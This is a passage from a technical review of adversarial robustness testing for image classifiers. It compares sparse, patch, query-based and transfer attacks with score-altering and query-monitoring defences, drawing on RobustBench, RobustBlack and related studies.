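Sparse-RS beat every white-box attack in the paper on all four models. CornerSearch did worse than PGD₀ even with 600,000 queries per image on ImageNet, so black-box search alone again gave no advantage.

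Sparse-RS was also tested on two classifiers of handwritten digits, ABS and Binary ABS, which had seemed robust to several kinds of change. To classify one image, these models run 50 steps of gradient descent from 1,000 starting points, so gradient attacks take too much computation. Their designers had therefore used only black-box attacks. The best of these, changing 12 pixels, caused errors on 31% of images for ABS and 23% for Binary ABS. Sparse-RS raised the error rates to 55% and 51%. The sample was again only 100 images, but increases of 24 and 28 points are well beyond chance. The earlier test had allowed the same changes, so it missed these errors because its search was weak. Even a tester with full access to a model like this may need a good black-box attack.

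### Why gradients are a poor guide here

PGD works well under the ℓ∞ norm partly because the allowed changes form a convex set, meaning that the point halfway between any two of them is also allowed, so the attack can move gradually from one to the other. This isn't true of few-pixel changes. Under a 20-pixel limit, if two changes each alter 20 pixels and have none in common, their average alters 40 and breaks the limit. There are about 5 · 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, with no intermediate steps between one choice and another. After a gradient step, an attack like PGD₀ has to undo most of the change to get back to 20 pixels, and what remains may point in a different direction from the gradient. Zhong and Liu blame this for the masked gradients they found across few-pixel attacks.

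The size of the changes is a further problem. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small step, but a few-pixel attack changes a pixel completely. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) puts a limit on the error. If g is the gradient of the margin m at one pixel and v is the change to that pixel, then

|Δm − g · v| ≤ λC / 2,

where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. Under a small ℓ∞ budget, the corresponding error shrinks with the square of the step. Here v is as large as the pixel allows, so the error can exceed the predicted effect.

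The paper then measured how well the gradient predicted the effect of changing one more pixel. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on five ImageNet models it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. On two of the robust ImageNet models, changing the pixels that looked most promising made the model slightly more secure on average.

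Random search doesn't depend on these predictions. The paper illustrates the benefit with a simplified model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack needs ten of the 20 pixels it changes to be helpful. A search that ignores the gradient and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. If the gradient is useless and the attack accepts every step, its chance of success is at most about one in 70 million.

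### Giving white-box attacks the same budget

If the set of allowed changes explains the low few-pixel scores, a white-box attack with the same pixel limit should expose the weakness too. Zhong and Liu designed such an attack, Sparse-PGD. It splits the change into the colours of the pixels and a mask that selects which pixels to change. Each pixel has an importance score, which the attack adjusts using gradients, and the mask selects the 20 pixels with the highest scores. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, the attack draws new scores at random. Zhong and Liu combined two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS to make sparse-AutoAttack, now the usual few-pixel test.

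The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels. The first row is the network from the start of this section.

| Training | Better Sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (Wang and colleagues) | 9.9% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| ℓ2 (PORT) | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| ℓ1 (APGD) | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Few-pixel (sAT) | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Few-pixel (sTRADES) | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

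The first network's accuracy was 67.31% under AutoAttack and 9.9% under the white-box attack Sparse-PGD alone. Sparse-RS lowered it only about three points further, so nearly all of the drop came from allowing a different kind of change to the input. On the ℓ2 and ℓ1 models, Sparse-PGD was stronger than Sparse-RS.

The last two models, which Zhong and Liu trained against Sparse-PGD itself, gave very different results. Testing the first of them only with Sparse-PGD would give a robust accuracy of 75.3%, more than twice its accuracy under Sparse-RS. The test allowed the right changes, but the white-box search often failed to find them. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports a similar gap on CIFAR-100 at ten pixels, where a model trained with the same method had 56.8% accuracy under the better white-box attack and 41.6% under Sparse-RS. With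 the paper's own faster training method, the two figures were 54.4% and 54.3%, so training against few-pixel changes doesn't have to produce this gap.

Gradients can still be useful for proposing changes if the attack tests each change before keeping it. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* is a random search that favours pixels with promising gradients and uses the gradient's sign to choose their colours. Like Sparse-RS, it keeps a change only if the loss falls. On 17 of 18 main settings it was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within a point of it, and on eight it was significantly stronger. On 1,000 images, it reduced what again appears to be the network by Wang and colleagues to 3.1% accuracy, compared with 5.8% for Sparse-RS. When the attack accepted every change instead, the share of images it failed to break rose by 9 to 29 points. Sparse-RS was strong because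 of its rule for accepting changes, and a white-box attack can use the same rule.

Other white-box methods are much weaker on this network. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can minimise. In the same comparison, it left the network with 18.8% accuracy, partly because it searches for the smallest successful change rather than working within a fixed budget.

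### Patches

An adversarial patch also changes a small part of the image by any amount, but the changed pixels form a block. An attacker could print the patch as a sticker. A single patch of 5 by 5 pixels has only 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image. Once the position is fixed, the attack only has to adjust colours, and gradients work well for that.

White-box attacks do succeed more often here. Zhong and Liu found that one such patch reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 1.7% under the white-box Sparse-PGD and 7.5% under a version of the black-box Sparse-RS. When the attacks could change one full row of pixels, accuracy was 1.0% and 22.5%. Croce and colleagues also found a gap with 20 by 20 patches on ImageNet, where a white-box attack fooled a VGG network on 98.3% of images and their own black-box attack on 87.8%. The gap was larger when the attacks had to produce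 a particular wrong class, with success rates of 99.4% and 72.7% using 40 by 40 patches.

Robustness to changes in scattered pixels doesn't carry over fully to patches, even when the number of pixels is similar. The sTRADES model kept 61.7% accuracy when attacks could change 20 pixels anywhere, but only 26.7% when they could change one 5 by 5 patch. Training on patches of that size raised accuracy against such patches to 55.9%.

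### Movement, colour and combinations

An attacker can also bend an image slightly or shift its colours. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel changes many pixel values by a large amount, so the result can exceed the usual ℓ0 and ℓ∞ limits even though the picture looks almost the same.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 published CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack, most of them white-box, at 20 strengths each. Three types limited the change to the image using the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The others moved pixels, stretched the image elastically, shifted colours, altered the image's JPEG encoding in two ways, or limited the change using a measure of how different two images look to people.

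Since some attacks are harder to resist than others, they compared each model with one trained specifically against the attack in question:

competitiveness ratio = 100 · (model's accuracy under the attack) / (specialist's accuracy under the attack).

The highest average ratio for any model was 67.76. The highest worst-case ratio was only 3.30, so every model had less than 4% accuracy under at least one attack, compared with 10% for random guessing. This result depends on the attack strengths that Dai and colleagues chose. Many of them exceed what the defences were built for, so the result doesn't refute the designers' claims.

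The two attacks that distort the image's geometry were generally the hardest to resist. No model had an average ratio above 38.48 against elastic stretching or 50.35 against small movements of pixels. In a separate experiment, ResNets with 18 or 34 layers generally had higher ratios than those with 50 or 101. Dai and colleagues suggest the larger networks may have overfitted to the attacks used in training.

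Such broad tests are still unusual. According to *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), defences still focus mainly on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses six datasets and what it counts as 23 types of perturbation to evaluate models trained against ℓ∞ changes. Twelve of these types are AutoAttack's four attacks, each run under three norms, so they cover only three sets of allowed changes. The other 11 are common corruptions such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. None of the 23 is a few-pixel or patch attack.

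Most benchmarks also apply one kind of change at a time. *TESTNAV* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet-C, which applies 19 common corruptions separately at five levels of severity and so can't show how they interact. A model could pass every test and still fail on a picture that is slightly blurred and slightly too dark.

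## Can a defence pass by stopping only the black-box attack in the test?

AutoAttack relies on Square Attack to find adversarial examples when a model's gradients are masked. A defence that masks the gradients and stops Square Attack can therefore get a high score, even if nearly every image has an adversarial version within the budget. Designers can build such a defence unintentionally, because Square Attack is fairly easy to stop.

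### A retrained last layer

*ROPUST* (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that keeps the convolutional layers of an adversarially trained model and replaces its final classifying layer with a module built around an optical chip. The chip multiplies its input by a fixed matrix of random numbers. Neither the defender nor the attacker knows these numbers, so neither can compute exact gradients through the chip. The defence raised accuracy under attack on all nine RobustBench models tested.

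To find out why, they removed one part at a time on one of the models. Under the gradient attack APGD, accuracy fell sharply if the attacker knew the matrix, or if the layer before the chip was trained without the special method. Under Square Attack, removing any one part made no difference to accuracy. They then left out the module and retrained the model's ordinary last layer from scratch on unaltered images. This protected the model from Square Attack as well as the module had.

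Cappelli and colleagues call this result unexplained. Training on unaltered images doesn't normally make a classifier robust, so Square Attack probably became worse at finding adversarial examples that still existed. They give only Square Attack's result for the retrained model, so the experiment can't confirm this. But the result does mean that Square Attack was a poor check on this defence, whose hidden matrix also obstructed the gradient attacks.

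### Random noise

Square Attack keeps a change only if the model's scores improve, so it must compare two sets of scores reliably. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) disrupt this comparison by adding fresh random noise to every image a user submits. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) points out that query attacks rely on the scores belonging to exactly the image submitted, which is no longer true once noise is added. If changing a square lowers the margin by 0.005 but the noise moves the margin up or down by 0.02, the attack keeps or rejects squares almost at random. Gradient estimates also become less accurate, because dividing by a small step magnifies the noise.

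According to Qin and colleagues, the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is relative to the attacker's changes. More noise protects better but makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. Other defences add noise to the model's weights, its intermediate features or its scores. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a random factor, which changes the confidence scores but never the label.

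An attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and average the scores. If the noise is independent, averaging 100 queries per image makes the error ten times smaller, so the attack takes many more queries but remains possible. A white-box attacker can instead average gradients over the noise without using any queries. A transfer attacker doesn't compare scores and needs only an image that the model still misclassifies despite the noise. Noise in the input hinders label-only attacks, but random scaling doesn't, as its designers acknowledge.

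Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, left query attacks out of their tests because even a little randomness can defeat them. They gave the attacker some or all of the defence's training images and let the attacker query the defended model for labels. The attacker trained a substitute model on those labels, ran six white-box attacks on the substitute, and transferred the resulting adversarial images to the defended model. The attack is adaptive because the substitute learns to imitate the defence as well as the classifier.

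One study tested nine defences, most of them from leading conferences, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. On each dataset, seven of the nine improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. One defence, which applied a random series of image transformations, gained less than 25 points on CIFAR-10, even though its strongest version cut accuracy on unchanged images by more than 40 points. On Fashion-MNIST it gained more than 25 points, but one version that did so lost 15 points on unchanged images.

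The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 66.7 points, from a defence that uses several networks and rejects an image if they disagree. The defence also lowered ordinary accuracy by 17 points. Mahmood and colleagues think the rejections helped because the attacker can't use a rejected image to train the substitute model. They chose the 25-point threshold themselves, and they say they don't aim to call any defence broken. Their results are good evidence that most of these defences added little against a well-informed transfer attacker, however well the defences would have done against a random search.

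### Altered scores

A defender can also mislead a search without any randomness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, adjust the logits after the model has classified an image, so that the margin seems to get worse when the attack is making progress. They divide the possible margins into intervals of length τ and, in the linear version of the defence, reverse the slope inside each one:

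reported margin = c − (m − c),

where m is the true margin and c is the midpoint of its interval. With τ = 6, the interval from 0 to 6 has its midpoint at 3. If a change lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, and Square Attack discards the change. The reported margin is positive whenever the true one is, so the label stays the same. A second version uses a sine curve, which reverses the slope only in parts of each interval.

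The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Every row except the adversarial training row uses the same ordinary WideResNet.

| Defence | Unchanged images | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| Random input noise | 91.05% | 60.83% | 49.15% |
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 78.30% | 67.44% |
| Altered scores (linear) | 94.84% | 81.36% | 80.59% |

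The network with altered scores assigns almost exactly the same labels as the undefended network, so nearly every adversarial example that Square Attack found for the undefended network also fools it. Its true robust accuracy is therefore about 0.1% or less. Testing with Square Attack alone overestimated this accuracy by 80 points and made the network look like the most robust one.

A label-only attacker can find these images because the labels haven't changed, and a white-box attacker can find them by ignoring the altered scores and using the original logits. Transfer attacks work as well as before. Chen and colleagues state most of this, and write that their method would raise the AutoAttack score "in an undesirable manner" without improving worst-case robustness. RobustBench's entry conditions should exclude the method because it solves a small optimisation problem for every image, but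 a researcher can still run AutoAttack on such a model and publish the score.

### Attacks that know about the altered scores

Chen and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, one that searched in the opposite direction and one that searched in both directions. With 100 queries, these attacks lowered the linear version's accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31% and 62.91%. The sine version lost less than two percentage points, so the researchers concluded that it could withstand adaptive attacks.

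Two later papers overturned this conclusion with almost the same idea. The attack alternates between lowering the reported margin and raising it, switching whenever it gets stuck. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that this improved success rates against the sine version by more than 35%. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network originally classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They also tried two attacks that sometimes accept a worse image, one with a fixed probability and the other with a probability that falls over time (simulated annealing). The table gives accuracies for a WideResNet-50.

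| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Random noise | Sine | Linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternating direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Fixed chance of accepting | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

The linear version lost 51 points to the alternating attack. Random noise looks stable in this table, but none of the four attacks averages repeated answers, the obvious way to adapt an attack to noise.

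The last column is Fu, Guo and Luo's own defence. It splits each interval into many narrow strips. In half of them the reported margin falls when the true margin falls, and in the rest it rises. The attacker can't tell which kind of strip the current image is in, so changing direction doesn't help much. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a standard search with unlimited queries succeeds with probability at most

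p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋,

where p is the share of strips with the honest slope and s limits how much one step can change the margin. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the limit is 1 in 2,048. In the experiment the standard attack succeeded on 27.7% of images, so steps must often change the margin by more than that, or many images must start with a margin below τ, which the proof excludes.

Fu and colleagues present 60.9%, the result under simulated annealing, as the defence's worst case and describe it as a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side gains by changing strategy. This holds only for the few strategies in the table. Simulated annealing is a very weak attack here, since it left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, whereas the standard attack left 1.6%. The defence therefore accounts for less than three points of the 60.9%. It doesn't change any labels, so the true accuracy under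 attack is at most 1.6%, the same limit as without the defence. Fu and colleagues say that label-only attacks are outside their scope.

### Gradient Confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses the model's own gradients to decide how to alter its scores. For each image, the defence chooses new probabilities that make the attacker's apparent gradient point as far as possible from the true one, while limiting the total change and keeping the top label. It adds about 15% to the running time.

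With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.38% to 30.71%, compared with 43.41% for the sine defence. On an ImageNet vision transformer, it cut the rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, but the sine defence did better, at 26.74%.

Javeri and colleagues then tested the vision transformer with two adaptive attacks taken from work on other defences. One averages ten answers to cancel out randomness, and the other is the alternating attack. The table gives their success rates.

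| Defence | Averaging attack | Alternating attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 21.94% | 40.53% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% |

Gradient Confusion has the lowest worst-case figure, 30.12%, but ordinary Square Attack achieved 33.83% on the same model, so the adaptive attacks were weaker than the standard one. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence is deterministic and gives the same answer all ten times. The alternating attack exploits the regular ups and downs of the sine curve, which this defence doesn't have. The paper includes no attack designed for Gradient Confusion and no label-only attack, although the defence doesn't change the labels.

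There are signs that a better attack could succeed. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the defence turned the apparent gradient by an average of 25 to 28 degrees. With an error of 28 degrees, a small step in a random direction seems to help the attack when it hurts, or the reverse, about 28/180 of the time, or roughly one time in six. An attack that tolerates occasional errors of this kind might still make progress, though the angles on ImageNet were often larger, near 50 degrees.

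### Monitoring past queries

Some defences leave the image and the scores unchanged and try to detect the attack. Square Attack submits thousands of nearly identical images, so a service that stores past queries can check for similar images and reject them. Such a monitor would stop Square Attack in a benchmark without changing the classifier. It would have little to detect from white-box attackers, who can work on their own copy of the model, or from transfer attackers, who may need to submit only one image. Label-only attacks are easier to detect than score-based ones because they usually need more queries.

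*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested four monitors and found an adaptive attack with a 99% success rate against each. Designers responded with new monitors, and three of these reportedly reduced that attack's success to zero. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, re-examined all three in 2026:

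- GWAD looks at how each query differs from the one before and uses a classifier to recognise the pattern of an attack.
- QPA links similar queries into graphs and flags graphs with a suspicious structure.
- AdvQDet converts each image into a list of numbers that changes little under small alterations, and flags an image whose list is too close to a stored one.

GWAD had been tested only with ℓ2 attacks, and QPA almost only with them. The ordinary ℓ∞ version of Square Attack got past both. AdvQDet did much better against Square Attack, which succeeded on only 4.5% of images, all at the first query, when a monitor has no earlier queries to compare it with. Ali and colleagues therefore designed an attack that disguises its queries to look less alike.

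| Monitor | Attack | Success rate | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Ordinary Square Attack | 63.7% | 8.7% |
| QPA | Ordinary Square Attack | 32.5% | 98.1% |
| QPA | Disguised queries, one run | 34.5% | 2.6% |
| AdvQDet | Disguised queries, one run | 21.0% | 40.6% |
| AdvQDet | Disguised queries, ten runs | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | Disguised queries, ten runs | 21.5% | 69.0% |

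The attacks behind these figures stayed within the change to each image that the designers had allowed. Ali and colleagues also report a 75.5% success rate against AdvQDet, but they allowed changes of up to 0.09 instead of the original 0.05, so that result doesn't refute the original claim. The 39.0% result does refute it, although it comes from only 200 images and an attacker who gets ten attempts. Randomly cropping each image before classifying it nearly halved the success rate, so combining two imperfect defences helped in this case.

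AdvQDet also raised many false alarms on images that look alike. At the less strict of two similarity thresholds, it flagged all 60 images of one speed-limit sign and 91% of 720 images of another. When it flags an image, it returns the label of the most similar earlier image, so an honest user could get the wrong speed limit. According to Ali and colleagues, nobody has systematically tested such monitors against transfer attacks.

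### When adaptive tests fail

Gradient Confusion and the sine defence had both passed their designers' adaptive tests, which is common among defences that later fail. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences that claimed white-box robustness, drawn from three leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers included an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences and found that most added no robustness. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail, but they did not choose them based on whether the attacks succeeded.

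Researchers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One defence, The Odds are Odd, adds noise to an image and flags it if the logits change in an unusual way. Its designers tested it with standard attacks that average over the noise. These attacks produce images that are more or less sensitive to noise than normal ones, so the detector caught them. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an image whose logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and to 0% when they also averaged over the noise. The same defence had gained up to 31.9 points in the transfer tests by Mahmood and colleagues, so its performance against one black-box attack did not indicate its worst-case performance.

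Another defence, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then make the output jump, which makes the gradient unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from the outputs for 20,000 slightly changed copies of the image and used it to run 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, below that of the same adversarially trained network without the defence. The attack used the model's outputs much as a score-based attack does, but with far more queries than a black-box test would normally allow.

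The successful attacks required no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Most of the work went into finding which part of a defence mattered and choosing a loss that measured success. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack therefore can't replace them, and neither can a fixed list of "adaptive" attacks like the two used on Gradient Confusion.

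### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that they never aimed at worst-case robustness. Chen and colleagues argue that an outside attacker sees only a model's outputs and has to use queries and effort to find out which defence is running. Score-based attacks can succeed within dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands, so stopping score-based attacks removes the easiest option. Chen and colleagues' method does this without retraining the model, and it also made the confidence scores slightly more accurate.

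This argument is reasonable, but it supports a claim about how many queries an attack needs, not about robust accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 results support the claim that standard Square Attack breaks only about 15% of correctly classified images within 2,500 queries, but not that the other 85% have no adversarial version. Altering the scores also can't force an attacker to use more queries than a label-only attack needs, because the labels don't change, and a successful transfer attack might take a single query.

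The extra difficulty for the attacker also depends on keeping the defence secret. On ImageNet, an attacker who knew to alternate direction broke 77.8% of the images protected by the linear version, up from 26.6% with the same 2,500 queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), on defences for language models, takes the stricter view that an evaluation should test whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break.

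## How often do black-box attacks succeed against the benchmark's strongest models?

Most of the failures in the previous sections involved small networks, unusual defences or kinds of change that the benchmark doesn't test. On the adversarially trained models at the top of RobustBench, black-box attacks that stay within the benchmark's budget succeed much less often than AutoAttack. The most direct evidence comes from RobustBlack, in which Djilani and colleagues ran 14 black-box attacks on nine models from the ImageNet leaderboard, using RobustBench's 5,000 images and its ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

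Ten of the attacks were pure transfer attacks, mostly PGD variants designed to keep an adversarial example from depending too closely on the surrogate. Two, Square Attack and the label-only SignFlip, used only queries. The other two combined surrogates with queries. BASES builds each adversarial example on ten surrogates at once and adjusts each surrogate's weight based on the target's outputs. TREMBA trains a network to generate adversarial changes for four surrogates, then searches the changes this network can produce. None of the surrogates had adversarial training.

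The table gives attack success rates for five of the nine targets.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | Better of BASES and TREMBA | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 4.06% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 3.56% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 3.22% | 2.78% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 1.38% | 1.04% |
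| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.26% | 1.14% |

The three ResNets had standard adversarial training, while ConvNeXt-B and Swin-L also had extensive pretraining and data augmentation. Swin-L, a vision transformer, ranked first at the time with a robust accuracy of 59.56%. The study doesn't include the current leader, which reaches 62.12%.

On Swin-L, AutoAttack succeeded three times as often as Square Attack and more than 15 times as often as any other black-box attack. Some of those other attacks work well against ordinary models. TREMBA fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 89.56% of images but the adversarially trained one on only 3.56%, and BASES's success rate fell from 81.08% to 2.83%. Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a reasonable proxy for robustness to black-box attacks. Their results support this for adversarially trained models, which made up nearly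 all of the models they tested.

In the paper's summary of the ResNet-50 experiment, Square Attack's success rate drops from 79.04% to 16.06%, apparently because of adversarial training. But the main text gives 79% as the attack's success rate at a budget of 16/255 with twice as many queries. The two numbers may therefore come from different budgets, so the drop is not good evidence about the defence.

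### More queries and larger budgets

Djilani and colleagues gave Square Attack 1,000 queries per image, a fifth of the number it gets in AutoAttack, so a longer run would probably have broken more images and narrowed the threefold gap on Swin-L. Other black-box attacks can also come much closer to AutoAttack's success rate, as GreedyPixel did on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models.

Extra iterations and queries helped less when the attack relied on ordinary surrogates. Quadrupling the iterations raised TREMBA's success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 3.56% to 5.24% and did not improve BASES. At the much larger perturbation budget of 16/255, doubling the queries raised TREMBA's rate from 32.67% to 37.79%. That gain of five percentage points on 5,000 images is much larger than chance would explain, although Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible.

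BlackboxBench is less reassuring. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations, each testing one attack on one target in one setting. Two label-only random searches, RayS and SFA, succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence they faced on ImageNet. MCG, which combines a surrogate with queries, had a success rate only 10% to 15% lower against defended models than against an undefended ResNet-50. These were targeted attacks, which are harder than the untargeted ones in RobustBlack.

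The difference in settings probably explains most of the contrast. Zheng and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, almost twice 4/255, and up to 100,000 queries per image. Their robust targets were also weaker. One was a ResNet-50 trained against changes of only 1/255, less than a seventh of the attack budget. Most of the 14,950 evaluations are of transfer attacks, and only three of the 17 ImageNet models used as targets for those attacks were adversarially trained. The benchmark is a good guide to which black-box attacks are strongest, but it provides little evidence of how often they succeed against leading defences.

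### Robust surrogates

The transfer attacks in RobustBlack did badly partly because they used ordinary surrogates instead of adversarially trained ones. In another experiment, Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2. For BASES and TREMBA, they also used an adversarially trained Swin-B. The table compares success rates on the robust Swin-L and on an ordinary ResNet-50.

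| Attack | Swin-L, ordinary surrogates | Swin-L, robust surrogates | Ordinary ResNet-50, ordinary surrogates | Ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.51% | 8.94% | 51.62% | 15.96% |
| GHOST | 0.53% | 8.16% | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| LGV | 1.10% | 1.57% | 87.39% | 81.34% |
| TREMBA | 1.25% | 4.40% | 89.56% | 67.54% |
| BASES | 1.26% | 12.55% | 81.08% | 17.94% |

With the Swin-B surrogate, BASES became ten times as successful on Swin-L, reaching 12.55% and overtaking Square Attack's 8.65%. AutoAttack therefore does not include the type of black-box attack that was strongest on this model. But the surrogate came from the same researchers as Swin-L and had the same type of training, so 12.55% may be close to the best an attacker could do with this method, and it is still less than half of AutoAttack's rate.

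LGV hardly benefited, because it continues training its surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking. Djilani and colleagues found that the surrogates' robust accuracy had fallen to zero after this step. GHOST only makes small random changes to the surrogate's internal connections, which left robust accuracy at about 51.5%.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, confirmed the effect on many more models. They ran nine transfer attacks, including AutoAttack on a surrogate, against 83 defended models from RobustBench and 80 ordinary ones, using the leaderboard's perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack from an ordinary surrogate lowered the defended models' average accuracy by 4.61 percentage points, compared with 17.19 for the most damaging attack from a defended surrogate. On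 ImageNet, the drops were 3.67 and 8.15 points.

Fenaux and colleagues say earlier studies severely underestimated transfer attacks by using only undefended surrogates. That is fair as a comparison between transfer attacks, but even the stronger ones were much weaker than a direct white-box test. They left the defended models with average accuracies of 70.53% on CIFAR-10 and 63.51% on ImageNet, compared with 53.44% and 46.69% under AutoAttack on a somewhat different set of leaderboard models.

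Using a robust surrogate seemed to matter more than which one was used. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten CIFAR-10 models from across the robustness ranking and used each to attack the other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

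An attacker who can't tell whether the target is defended has to guess which surrogate to use. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which each side chooses between a defended and an undefended model. For a given attack, revealing the choice lowered the defender's accuracy by at most 1.04 points. Secrecy helped little because defended models were usually the better choice.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found an even larger effect, but under conditions very different from the leaderboard's. They trained 36 network architectures and tested transfer on a subset with 2,000 ImageNet images. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% accuracy against attacks crafted on ordinary surrogates and 13.16% against attacks crafted on adversarially trained ones. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times RobustBench's, and the models had "free" adversarial training,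 which saves compute by using each gradient calculation to update both the model and the adversarial example.

Awad and colleagues' results for ordinary targets contradict the other two studies. They found that adversarially trained surrogates also worked better against these targets, leaving 26.58% accuracy compared with 32.88% for ordinary surrogates. Djilani and colleagues found adversarially trained surrogates about 35 points less successful on average against an ordinary ResNet-50, and Fenaux and colleagues also found them clearly worse. Awad and colleagues' less compute-intensive training may have made the surrogates only mildly robust, so they still shared many weaknesses with ordinary models. The larger budget may also have helped.

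In all three studies, robust surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against robust targets. A plausible reason is that robust and ordinary models rely on partly different patterns in an image. Zheng and colleagues measured which patterns, from coarse to fine, affect a model's output. Ordinary models responded to most of this range but ignored some of it, including the coarsest patterns. Adversarially trained models relied heavily on the parts that ordinary ones ignored. An attack on an ordinary surrogate therefore tends to change patterns that matter little to a robust target. Consistent with this, Djilani and colleagues found that, on 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets matched those of robust surrogates more closely than those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures.

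Two papers suggest that testing with transfer attacks is still unsettled. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input diversity, a common technique that randomly resizes the image while computing gradients on the surrogate, can either help or hurt transfer. It warns that testers who overlook this effect may underestimate the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) says that transfer attacks have had no standardised benchmark, and proposes one. That claim is a little too strong, since BlackboxBench already ranks 30 transfer attacks, though mostly on ordinary targets.

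### Images that AutoAttack failed to break

As in the earlier example with ten pictures, an attack with a low success rate may still break images that the white-box attacks missed. On Swin-L, AutoAttack succeeded on 25.98% of images and BASES with robust surrogates on 12.55%. Their combined success rate is between 25.98%, if AutoAttack also broke every image that BASES broke, and 38.53%, if they broke no images in common.

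Djilani and colleagues report only the totals for each attack, not the overlap, so the true figure could lie anywhere in this range. Even a very weak attack could matter. SignFlip's 1.65% on Swin-L corresponds to roughly 80 images. If ten of those had survived AutoAttack, robust accuracy would fall by 0.2 percentage points, which is enough to trigger RobustBench's warning when Square Attack causes the drop.

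White-box attacks probably also break most of the images that black-box attacks break. In the earlier tests by Melis and colleagues and by Uesato and colleagues, a score-based attack on adversarially trained models broke almost no images that the white-box attacks had missed. But neither test included a transfer attack from a robust surrogate.

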